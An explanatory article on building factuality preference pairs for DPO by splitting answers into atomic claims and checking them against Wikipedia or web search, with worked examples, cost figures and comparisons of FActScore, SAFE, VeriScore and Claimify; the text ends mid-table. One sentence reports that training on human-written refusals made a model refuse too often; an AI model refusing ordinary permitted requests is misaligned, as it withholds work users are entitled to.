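# Labeling factuality preference pairs by checking claims against retrieved evidence

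## What the labels are and how a model learns from them

Large language models write fluent answers that mix true and false statements. Factuality preference tuning is one way to make the false ones rarer through further training. The developer has the model answer the same prompt several times, works out which answers are more accurate, and trains the model to make answers like those more probable. This requires a label on each pair of answers that marks the more accurate one. People can supply the labels, or software can do so by splitting each answer into single statements and checking each one against Wikipedia or web search results.

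### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "Tell me a bio of Bridget Moynahan" and a model returns these two answers on two tries.

> Answer A: Bridget Moynahan is an actress and former model, born in 1971. She made her television debut in *Sex and the City* in 1998 and her film debut in *Coyote Ugly* in 2000. She is best known as Erin Reagan in *Blue Bloods*.

> Answer B: Bridget Moynahan is an actress and former model, born in 1971. She made her television debut in *Six Degrees* in 1999 and her film debut in *I, Robot* in 2004. She is best known as Erin Reagan in *Blue Bloods*.

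The answers match in length, tone and confidence, so a reader who wants accuracy has to look up the facts to choose between them. According to her Wikipedia article, she made her television debut in a 1999 guest appearance on *Sex and the City* and her film debut in *Coyote Ugly* in 2000. Answer A gets one year wrong, while Answer B gets the show, the film and the film's year wrong, so that reader would pick A.

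People who compare long answers often don't look things up, or don't do so thoroughly. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared human annotators with AI annotators that could use outside tools, and on long factual answers the human choices matched the ground truth less often than the AI choices did. It also cites earlier work in which an assertive tone skewed how many errors people perceived. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) warn that preference training can reinforce false statements when human or model judges reward fluency and confidence.

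Checking claims by hand is slow and expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelance fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies by three AI systems against Wikipedia. A batch of three biographies took about 25 minutes, and each biography cost about $4. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, put this at roughly nine minutes per biography and about $2,000 for 505 of them. That is affordable for a single evaluation, but training needs far more answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts to build their pairs. At nine minutes and $4 per answer, checking those 40,000 answers by hand would take about 6,000 hours and cost about $160,000.

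Newer figures vary widely, probably because "checking" covers different amounts of reading. For a Japanese benchmark, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators judge each of 1,952 claims. The annotators worked through up to ten web pages per claim and copied out the passage that decided it. This took 294 hours and cost $7.50 per claim, or about $86 per answer. *MUCH* (2025) reports that people labeled about 350 claims an hour when they only had to sort them into correct and incorrect. Even at that speed, the full dataset would have taken them about 100 hours, whereas language models labeled it for about $50.

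### Claims, evidence and precision

In this line of work, a factual error is a statement that is false or that conflicts with the knowledge source, a body of text the developer has chosen to trust. The source may be one Wikipedia article, a copy of all of Wikipedia, or the results of a live web search. Min and colleagues deliberately tie their score to a named source because sources can disagree and readers trust different ones.

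The unit of checking is the atomic claim, a short statement carrying one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse. Of the three sentences in Answer A, the middle one contains an error, and the same holds for Answer B. A checker that passes or fails whole sentences would give both answers two out of three and could not rank them. Min and colleagues found the same problem in real output, where 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Splitting the two biographies into claims separates them:

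| Subject of the claim | Answer A | Verdict | Answer B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | actress | supported | actress | supported |
| Earlier career | model | supported | model | supported |
| Year of birth | 1971 | supported | 1971 | supported |
| Television debut, show | *Sex and the City* | supported | *Six Degrees* | not supported |
| Television debut, year | 1998 | not supported | 1999 | supported |
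| Film debut, title | *Coyote Ugly* | supported | *I, Robot* | not supported |
| Film debut, year | 2000 | supported | 2004 | not supported |
| Best-known role | Erin Reagan | supported | Erin Reagan | supported |

In an automatic system, a retriever and a verifier produce those verdicts. The retriever searches the knowledge source for passages relevant to a claim. The verifier, a language model, reads the claim and the passages and returns a verdict. The passages greatly affect the verdicts. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims from memory alone, it estimated the accuracy of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, at 82.1%, while human checkers had found 42.5%. With retrieved passages in the prompt, its estimate fell to 47.6%.

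Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all extracted claims:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Answer A scores 7/8 = 0.875 and Answer B scores 5/8 = 0.625. Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the texts in the source do not contradict one another. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there. The formula also ignores omissions, so an answer containing only the claim "Bridget Moynahan is an actress" would score 1.0, higher than both answers above.

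Answers A and B form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one labeled chosen and the other rejected. A is the chosen answer, and the margin (the difference in measured precision) is 0.25.

### How a preference pair changes the model

Most of this work trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, by minimizing this loss for each pair:

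$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training changes.
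- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss holds the model near the reference. A larger value keeps it nearer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0 into 0.5.

Each fraction measures how far training has moved the probability of one answer. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training Answer A is about 7.4 times as probable as it was (a logarithm of 2) and Answer B about one-twentieth as probable (a logarithm of −3). With $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket equals 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, its logistic value is about 0.62, and the loss has dropped to about 0.47.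 Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in the update is one minus that logistic value, so this pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.38 as the model learns to order the two answers correctly.

The DPO loss follows from two results. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model has a known best solution, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons, sets the probability of preferring one answer to $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and the negative log of the resulting probability is the DPO loss.

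This expression does not include precision. The verdicts only decide which answer becomes $y_c$ and which becomes $y_r$, so a pair that scores 0.875 against 0.625 produces the same loss as a pair that scores 0.95 against 0.10 whenever the model's probabilities have moved equally. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) make this their main criticism of DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They subtract an amount inside the $\sigma$ that grows with the gap between the scores, so the model must separate a pair by more when its scores are further apart. Chaduvula and colleagues add a similar margin, but they base it on a factual-or-not label for each answer, and they first swap any pair whose chosen answer is the less factual one. Under standard DPO, a pair with reversed labels pushes the model in the wrong direction as hard as a correct pair pushes it in the right one.

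The loss also applies to each answer as a whole. Training on the Moynahan pair raises the probability of everything in Answer A, including the false 1998, and lowers the probability of everything in Answer B, including the correct 1999. For wording that the two answers share, the increase and decrease roughly cancel. Over thousands of pairs, false claims should appear more often in the rejected answers, and the method relies on that difference.

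### From a measuring tool to a labeling tool

Min and colleagues built FActScore to compare finished models and did not use it to train any. Human checking was too expensive to repeat for every new release, so they automated it and scored 6,500 biographies written by 12 language models and by people. They estimate that checking these by hand would have cost $26,000.

In a paper released in 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024, Tian and colleagues used the score to create training labels. They called the method factuality tuning and the resulting models FactTune. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from a Llama model with seven billion parameters. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a smaller Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking compared them with Wikipedia. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher precision became the chosen answer. They then trained the model on these pairs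 with DPO, which was published the same year. On biographies, the tuned Llama-2 made about half as many errors per claim as Meta's chat version of that model. They also tried labels based on the model's own confidence, which required no outside text.

In the Wikipedia version, retrieval and verification happen only while the developer labels the pairs. The tuned model then answers from its own weights, with no search or added delay. The training is therefore a poor way to teach new facts. Earlier studies had found that language models show systematic signs of uncertainty on statements they are likely to get wrong. Tian and colleagues instead hoped that preference pairs would train a model to act on those signs and favor claims it tends to get right.

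Others have since extended the idea beyond Llama-2. Chen and colleagues scored answers with VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that checks claims against web search, and used DPO on the resulting pairs as a baseline for online reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's fresh answers during training. By 2026 such rewards were common enough that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used two of them as baselines. Offline pairs also remain in use. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its DPO data from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, and *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) extracts pairs from the verdicts of an imperfect verifier.

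### The pipeline and its decisions

1. Prompts and samples. The developer collects prompts that call for facts and draws several answers to each from the model due for training. This means deciding which subjects to cover, how many answers to draw and how much randomness to allow. For biographies, Tian and colleagues used 288 people and ten answers for each.
2. Claims. A language model splits every answer into atomic claims. How finely should it split, and what should happen to opinions, or to claims that make no sense outside their sentence?
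3. Evidence. Retrieval fetches passages for each claim. The developer picks the knowledge source and the number of passages, and a claim that is true but missing from the source will look unsupported.
4. Verdicts. The verifier marks each claim. Besides choosing the verifier, the developer needs a rule for unsettled claims, those that the passages neither support nor contradict.
5. Score. Dividing supported claims by all claims gives the precision of each answer. Here the developer decides whether precision alone should rank the answers or whether the amount of correct detail should count too.
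6. Pairs. Ten answers to one prompt allow 45 pairs. Tian and colleagues kept every pair with unequal scores, whereas Chen and colleagues kept at most one per prompt, the widest gap that passed their conditions.
7. Training. DPO runs on the finished pairs, with a value of $\beta$ and a reference model that the developer has to choose. A developer with a fast enough verifier may prefer online reinforcement learning.
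8. Checking. The tuned model answers prompts that it did not meet in training, and the developer measures whether its errors have fallen. If the tool that made the labels also does the measuring, the model may merely have learned that tool's mistakes, so the choice of a second instrument matters. Chen and colleagues trained against a faster rewrite of VeriScore and kept the original for the final test, which changes the implementation but leaves the method of checking the same.

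## Choosing prompts and sampling the answers to be ranked

The knowledge source limits which prompts will work. Tian and colleagues used only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, since FActScore compares each answer with a given article. GPT-3.5 wrote one prompt for each person, such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft", and six for each condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" Restricting the topics this way reduces the number of true claims that look unsupported, but it trains the model on two narrow tasks.

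A general assistant also handles requests where factual accuracy doesn't matter. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted to make such an assistant more factual without making it worse at everything else. They gave each instruction to their own fine-tuned Llama-2 70B and asked whether answering it would "need the factual knowledge from Wikipedia". Of 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, the model marked 1,013 as fact-based. These included a request for a brief history of coffee but not one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They also included a request to solve a cubic equation by Cardano's method, though Wikipedia can confirm only the method, not the roots of that equation.

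Lin and colleagues also tried building factuality pairs from every instruction, without the filter. This raised the tuned model's FActScore on biographies from 45.0% to 46.8%, but made the model less useful on general instructions, where it beat a baseline model in 46.8% of comparisons instead of 51.7%.

Chen and colleagues tried the same kind of filtering on WildChat, a large and varied collection of real chatbot conversations, but the filtering model could not reliably pick out fact-seeking questions and let many poor prompts through. They had Llama 4 write 7,000 new prompts instead. Each request included four WildChat prompts, as examples of what real users ask, and two from LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed factual answers. They used 3,000 of these new prompts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and 4,000 for preference pairs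 and reinforcement learning.

The paper's example prompts are explanatory questions, such as "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?" Answers to these contain fewer names and dates than biographies do, but supervised fine-tuning and DPO on such prompts still raised Llama-3.1 8B's precision on biographies from 25.9% to 46.6%.

### Whose answers to rank

Trying to make the chosen answers more accurate by letting the model read Wikipedia before writing them backfired in Lin and colleagues' pilot study on the pretrained Llama-2 7B.

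Lin and colleagues chose 500 people of varied nationalities, professions and degrees of fame for training, and 183 others for testing. Five of the 500 served as worked examples in the prompt. For each of the remaining 495, the pretrained model wrote ten biographies from memory and ten more using retrieved Wikipedia passages. Lin and colleagues used these texts for two supervised fine-tuning runs and two DPO runs. For one DPO run, they ranked each person's from-memory biographies by FActScore and kept every pair with unequal scores, as Tian and colleagues had done. For the other, they labeled the retrieval-assisted biographies as preferred over the from-memory ones.

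| Model | Answers to imitate or prefer | Rejected answers | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | none | none | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, reading retrieved passages | none | none | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | its own | none | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | retrieval-assisted | none | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | its own, higher-scoring | its own, lower-scoring | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
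| DPO | retrieval-assisted | its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieval-assisted biographies had a FActScore of 55.4, compared with 39.1 for the pretrained model's own. Training the model to prefer them lowered its score to 23.5, with about 13 more wrong claims per biography than the pretrained model and about two fewer correct ones. Training on rankings of the model's own answers instead raised the score to 41.6, only 2.5 points above the pretrained model. FActScore was also used both to choose these pairs and to evaluate the result.

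Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is that retrieved passages contain facts the model has never stored. For example, a model that hasn't stored a minor actor's birthplace can still write the right town when the article is in its prompt. Training then raises the probability of that town when the article is absent, even though the model has no stored link between the name and the town. The model can still learn the general pattern that a good biography names a birthplace. Asked about someone new, it fills in a plausible town, which is usually wrong. The claim counts fit this explanation, since most of the damage consists of extra wrong claims.

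But the pilot does not isolate this cause. Lin and colleagues did not measure which facts the model knew, and they used one small model. The retrieval-assisted answers also came from a different prompt, so they may have differed from the others in wording, order and format, and DPO reinforces any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers. *DCRM* (2025) distinguishes pairs written by one model from pairs whose answers come from different sources. In the pilot, DPO succeeded with answers from one source and failed with answers from two.

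Supervised fine-tuning uses no rejected answers, and training on the retrieval-assisted answers this way lowered the score by only 2.2 points, from 37.9 to 35.7. Most of the collapse appeared only when DPO contrasted answers from the two sources. A simple preference for length would not explain the collapse, because the retrieval-assisted biographies contained slightly fewer claims than the model's own, at least for the people in the test set.

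Later work shows that style differences alone can harm training. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies pairs whose chosen and rejected answers come from different models. On grade-school math problems, features such as bold type and hash marks were enough to tell the two models' answers apart, and the paper links this shortcut to unstable DPO training and worse results.

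Yamamoto and Kawahara (*Style-Debiased DPO*, 2026) started with a model already trained on the documents in question and labeled a reference answer as preferred over the model's own. The model's own answer was factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs, so standard DPO penalized correct statements for their wording and did not improve accuracy. Accuracy did improve, with the same reference answers, when they reversed the labels on the pairs where the model was correct and used weights that made the style differences cancel out.

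The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a case that involved no new facts, in which developers paired unsafe requests with refusals. Human-written refusals, which had low probability under the model, made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Refusals that the model generated itself caused neither problem.

There is also good evidence that training on unknown facts does harm, though it comes from supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained models on short questions, half of which the models could already answer. Accuracy on other facts the models had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as they learned the unknown half. When the training set held only known facts, accuracy stayed level.

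Kaplan and colleagues explain the loss differently from Lin and colleagues. When they taught models invented facts about entities with realistic names, the models forgot real facts about similar entities. A million invented facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. If the loss came from a learned habit of guessing, it should have appeared in both cases, so they attribute it to interference between similar stored facts.

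Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied answers more like the pilot's long ones. They varied the share of claims in the training answers that the model, Qwen3 4B, could recall before training, and kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. The share of supported claims in the tuned model's biographies was 39.1% after training on only unknown claims, 39.5% with an even mix and 51.8% with only known claims. Part of that last gain came from the model declining to write more of the biographies. It declined 214 of 500 after training on only known claims, compared with 4 after training on only unknown ones.

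*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares human-written reference documents with the model's own text as training material, for three models of seven billion parameters and three subject areas. The study used the same number of claims from each source and had a single model rewrite them as prose, which should remove much of the difference in style. When it kept only the claims in the model's own text that the reference documents supported, training on them gave higher accuracy than training on the references in all nine combinations of model and subject. For Llama-2 on biographies, accuracy was 60.5% with the model's own text and 32.9% with the references. With randomly chosen claims from the model's own text, accuracy was higher than with the references in only six of the nine combinations.

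Training on a model's own answers is therefore not enough unless their claims are checked. Becker and colleagues also reproduced the supervised stage of FLAME, which trains on the model's own answers without checking them, and found it no better than ordinary fine-tuning (34.0% of biography claims supported, against 36.0%). Checking the claims first and rewriting each answer from the supported ones gave 42.3%.

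A developer doesn't need to know how much of the pilot's collapse came from unknown facts and how much from style, because drawing both answers from the model in training avoids most of both problems. The developer can use the verdicts to check this. Answers from a closely related model may also work. Tian and colleagues describe drawing their answers from the first Llama model, so they appear to have trained Llama-2 on its predecessor's answers, and Llama-2's accuracy on biographies still rose from 70.1% to 89.5%.

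### How many answers, and how varied

| Work | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Possible pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | biographies | 10 | 45 |
| Tian and colleagues | medical questions | 6 | 15 |
| Lin and colleagues, pilot | biographies | 10 | 45 |
| Lin and colleagues, main method | mixed instructions | 4 | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues | synthetic questions | 10 | 45 |
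| *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* | ELI5, a set of long-form questions | 8 | 28 |

Tian and colleagues chose ten and six so that both tasks would yield a similar number of pairs, about 13,000 each.

The answers to one prompt differ because the model picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities by raising each to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. Tian and colleagues used 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lin and colleagues used 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely words that together hold 90% of the probability. If a model gives one birth year a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 0.88 and 0.12. Lower temperatures make the answers more alike, which leaves fewer differences to rank.

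The wording of the sampling prompt also affects how far apart the answers score, because asking for more detail raises the number of claims per answer. Chen and colleagues told the model to "provide as many specific details and examples as possible" and showed it two worked examples in which the writer recalls facts, double-checks them and leaves out the doubtful ones.

A simple calculation shows what extra samples buy. Suppose every answer contains 25 claims, each independently true with probability 0.7, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The precision of an answer then averages 0.7, with a standard deviation of

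$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{25}} \approx 0.092$$

The distribution is close to normal. For a normal distribution, the average gap between the best and worst of a given number of samples is a known multiple of the standard deviation.

| Answers sampled | Multiple | Average gap in precision | Gap in claims out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 0.23 | 5.8 |
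| 10 | 3.08 | 0.28 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 0.34 | 8.6 |

Going from four answers to ten widens the gap by about 0.09, and going from ten to twenty adds only 0.06, while the amount of checking grows in proportion to the number of answers. Sampling more answers also leaves fewer prompts without a usable pair. Under these assumptions, about 13% of prompts with four answers would have no pair more than 0.1 apart, compared with well under 1% with ten. Chen and colleagues, who required a margin above 0.1 and answers of similar length, got 3,700 pairs from their 4,000 prompts, or about 92%. The length requirement probably excluded some of the other 8%.

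Claims in real answers are not independent, so the gap between the best and worst answers can be larger or smaller than independence would predict. Claims are often wrong together. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name gets the birthplace, employer and awards wrong. If the truth of any two claims in an answer has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 0.17, and the best and worst of ten answers differ by about 0.5. A model can also repeat the same statements in every sample, which narrows the gap. If 15 of the 25 claims never change and only the other 10 vary, the gap for ten answers shrinks to about 0.18.

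The gap also depends on the number of claims. For ten answers, it is about 0.5 with 8 claims per answer instead of 25, and about 0.2 with 50. When answers to the same prompt vary in length, the highest and lowest scores will therefore tend to come from the short ones.

The spread also narrows as models improve. If each of the 25 claims is true with probability 0.95, the best and worst of ten answers differ by only about 0.12, or three claims. A developer tuning such a model can sample more answers or choose prompts about subjects the model knows less well.

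## Splitting answers into claims

In the calculations above, the number of claims in each answer was given. In practice, a language model has to extract the claims, and its choices affect both S and T before the verifier reads any passages.

### One biography, split well and badly

Take this invented biography of an invented botanist.

> Ragna Ellquist was a Swedish botanist, born in 1902. She studied in Uppsala and described 40 species of moss. Her field notes are a joy to read. She wrote *Mosses of the North*, which came out in 1938, and died in Lund.

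Ordinary software first cuts the answer into sentences, and a language model then turns each sentence into claims. The first sentence yields Ragna Ellquist's nationality, profession and year of birth. The second yields two claims, and the model should write her name into both. "Ragna Ellquist studied in Uppsala" is a good claim because a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer and could check it in an encyclopedia. The sentence about her field notes is an opinion and should yield no claims. The last sentence yields her authorship of the book, its year and her place of death.

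Suppose her encyclopedia article confirms all of this except two numbers, giving 14 species and 1948 instead. Then T = 8, S = 6 and P = 0.75. Each row below makes one change to that list.

| Change to the list of claims | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 8 | 0.750 |
| "She studied in Uppsala" replaces the version with her name, and a web search finds nothing that fits | 5 | 8 | 0.625 |
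| "She described 40 species of moss" replaces the version with her name, and the search finds another woman who did | 7 | 8 | 0.875 |
| The model adds the opinion about her field notes | 6 | 9 | 0.667 |
| The model adds a near-duplicate, "Ragna Ellquist was a botanist from Sweden" | 7 | 9 | 0.778 |
| The model over-splits the false claim, adding "Ragna Ellquist described species" and "Ragna Ellquist described species of moss" | 8 | 10 | 0.800 |
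| The model joins Uppsala and the 40 species in one claim, and the verifier rejects it | 5 | 7 | 0.714 |
| The model joins them, and the verifier accepts the claim because half of it is true | 6 | 7 | 0.857 |

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the error in the last row, a recurring pattern in which verifiers mark a composite claim as supported when the evidence supports only part of it.

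If an answer has T claims and precision P, adding one supported claim raises precision by (1 − P)/(T + 1), and adding one unsupported claim lowers it by P/(T + 1). At P = 0.75, a stray opinion counted as an unsupported claim therefore lowers precision three times as much as a duplicate of a supported claim raises it. Both effects are smaller in longer answers. At the same precision, the opinion lowers the score by about 0.08 in an answer with 8 claims and about 0.03 in one with 25.

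If the extractor makes the same mistake in both answers of a pair, much of the error cancels, but a mistake that affects one answer more can distort the margin between their scores. For example, two biographies of Ellquist could make the same eight claims, with one also adding three opinions. An extractor that turns those opinions into unsupported claims scores the biographies 0.75 and 0.55, a margin of 0.2. DPO then trains the model to leave out opinions, even though neither answer is more accurate.

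### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore extract claims

For FActScore, Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT to break text into facts one sentence at a time. Human annotators who revised the output split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model split too finely more often than too coarsely.

This prompt leaves pronouns in place and extracts everything. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it produced a claim that begins "His notable film credits". The pronoun is harmless because FActScore checks every claim against Flaherty's own Wikipedia article, but extracting everything can be a problem. One sentence in a biography of Ylona Garcia listed television shows she had appeared in, and the model produced claims that she appeared in each show and claims that each title is a TV show. When Wikipedia did not support an appearance, the human annotators marked the claim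 that the title is a TV show as irrelevant. In the published human scores, such claims count toward T but not S. The automatic version returns only true or false, so it can credit an answer for correctly describing a show that Garcia was never in.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) keeps FActScore's splitting prompt nearly unchanged and adds two steps for each claim. A model first rewrites vague references, because SAFE searches Google and a claim about "his" film credits could match anyone. The model then drops the claim if it isn't relevant to the prompt being answered.

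In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) tested these steps on five texts. The relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For a question about how beautifully decorated castles once looked and whether any were especially beautiful, the check dropped the construction dates of a castle that the answer had given as an example. The test was small, and Song and colleagues were proposing a rival method.

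VeriScore extracts claims in one step. The model receives a marked sentence with up to three sentences before it, one after it and the user's question. It extracts claims only from the marked sentence, using the surrounding text to fill in names. Its instructions are to leave out opinions, advice, hypotheticals and stories, and to output "No verifiable claim" if nothing remains.

A VeriScore claim should describe one event or state, with the time and place needed to identify it, whereas FActScore aims for the smallest possible claims. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one claim in VeriScore, and the verifier must find support for every part. If only the year were wrong, VeriScore would count zero of one claims as supported, while a pipeline that split off the year and the place would count two of three.

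Some statements also lose their meaning when split. Evidence that Chuck Norris won a karate championship, and that people regard him as a great martial artist, does not show that the win solidified his reputation. VeriScore keeps such statements whole, which makes its claims longer and harder to check. Its claims from answers to ELI5 questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies.

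Three annotators compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. They had to pick the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt asks for. Song and colleagues left SAFE's relevance check out of this comparison to save time.

A more recent pipeline, in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), goes back to separate steps. GPT-5.1 splits each sentence into claims and makes them self-contained. Later steps rewrite incomplete claims, filter out irrelevant ones and remove redundant ones. Removing redundant claims became necessary because restoring the missing context made many claims nearly identical.

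### Entailment, coverage and self-contained wording

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes three tests for a claim extractor, including entailment and coverage. Entailment means that a claim must be true if the source text is true. Coverage means that the claims capture all the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest. For example, from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extractor takes the numbers of stars and stripes, while a poor one extracts that the flag is iconic and has "numerous stars and stripes".

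The remaining test is whether a claim is self-contained. Annotators often disagree about how much context a claim needs, so Metropolitansky and Larson measure whether adding context changes the verdict. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, the system searches for evidence for both versions, and the verifier judges both. Their example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim is understandable on its own, but a search could find that Smith opposes health care regulation, and the verifier would then reject a claim drawn from a true sentence.

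They do not score atomicity because splitting has no clear end point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim for each state, but a model could split further into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They also cite earlier studies in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking.

The paper that introduced Claimify compares four extraction methods, including Claimify, all run with GPT-4o on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. Another of the methods, DnD, splits and rewrites sentences in one prompt.

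| Method | Claims | Entailed by the answer | Verifiable content covered | Unverifiable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

SAFE produced about three times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers, and it extracted claims from over 90% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as containing none. With SAFE's claims, T therefore depends partly on how many opinions and pleasantries an answer contains. VeriScore avoids this but misses nearly half of the checkable content, so errors in the missed part don't affect P. Claimify looks like the best compromise, though its designers also designed the tests.

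The methods differed much less on self-contained wording. With Google Search as the source, adding the missing context reversed the verdict for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the method. Some of these reversals may come from inconsistent search results or verdicts, but the wording of a claim is still a substantial source of error.

### Duplicates, titles and unstable lists

Manual reviews of recent extractors are more favorable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. All but one matched the answer, 13 made no sense on their own, and the extractor missed three others. A similar review in *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, found extraction problems in 11 of 120 text segments. Correcting the claims and scoring them again changed the scores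 of those 11 segments by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 by 0.006.

The review of 410 claims did not look for duplicates, and a claim can match its answer and still distort the score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five factuality methods and found several such cases when they scored the answers with VeriScore. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, the extractor turned a list of her songs into claims that were only titles, such as "Come to Jesus", and the verifier marked them as supported. Another biography got separate credit for "was a community leader" and "was an community leader". Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims.

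Removing exact duplicates is not enough to eliminate repeated claims. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed them within each sentence, the total fell only from 73,681 to 73,229 claims. Near-duplicates differ by a word or come from different sentences, so a filter has to compare meanings across the whole answer.

The lists also vary from run to run. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers got identical lists of claims. Many of the differences may be harmless. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a smaller model that they had trained to imitate it. The outputs matched exactly in 44% of 300 cases, and many of the others differed only in word order.

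Other differences change the score. If an answer has 18 supported claims out of 25, its precision is 0.72. If a second run merges two of the supported claims and adds an opinion that counts as unsupported, the answer has 17 supported claims out of 25, and its precision is 0.68. This difference seldom matters when the best and worst of ten answers are 0.28 apart, but it can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores.

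### FLAME's sentence filter

If opinions and pleasantries distort the score, a developer could remove them before extraction. Lin and colleagues tried this in FLAME. They used the model that had picked out fact-based instructions to judge each sentence in much the same way, and computed precision only from the sentences it marked as factual. For example, an answer about the Commodore 64 might begin with "Of course.", which needs no checking.

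| Training | Biography FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without factuality pairs | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| With factuality pairs, every sentence checked | 45.0 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| With factuality pairs, only "factual" sentences checked | 42.9 | 25.5 | 36.8 |

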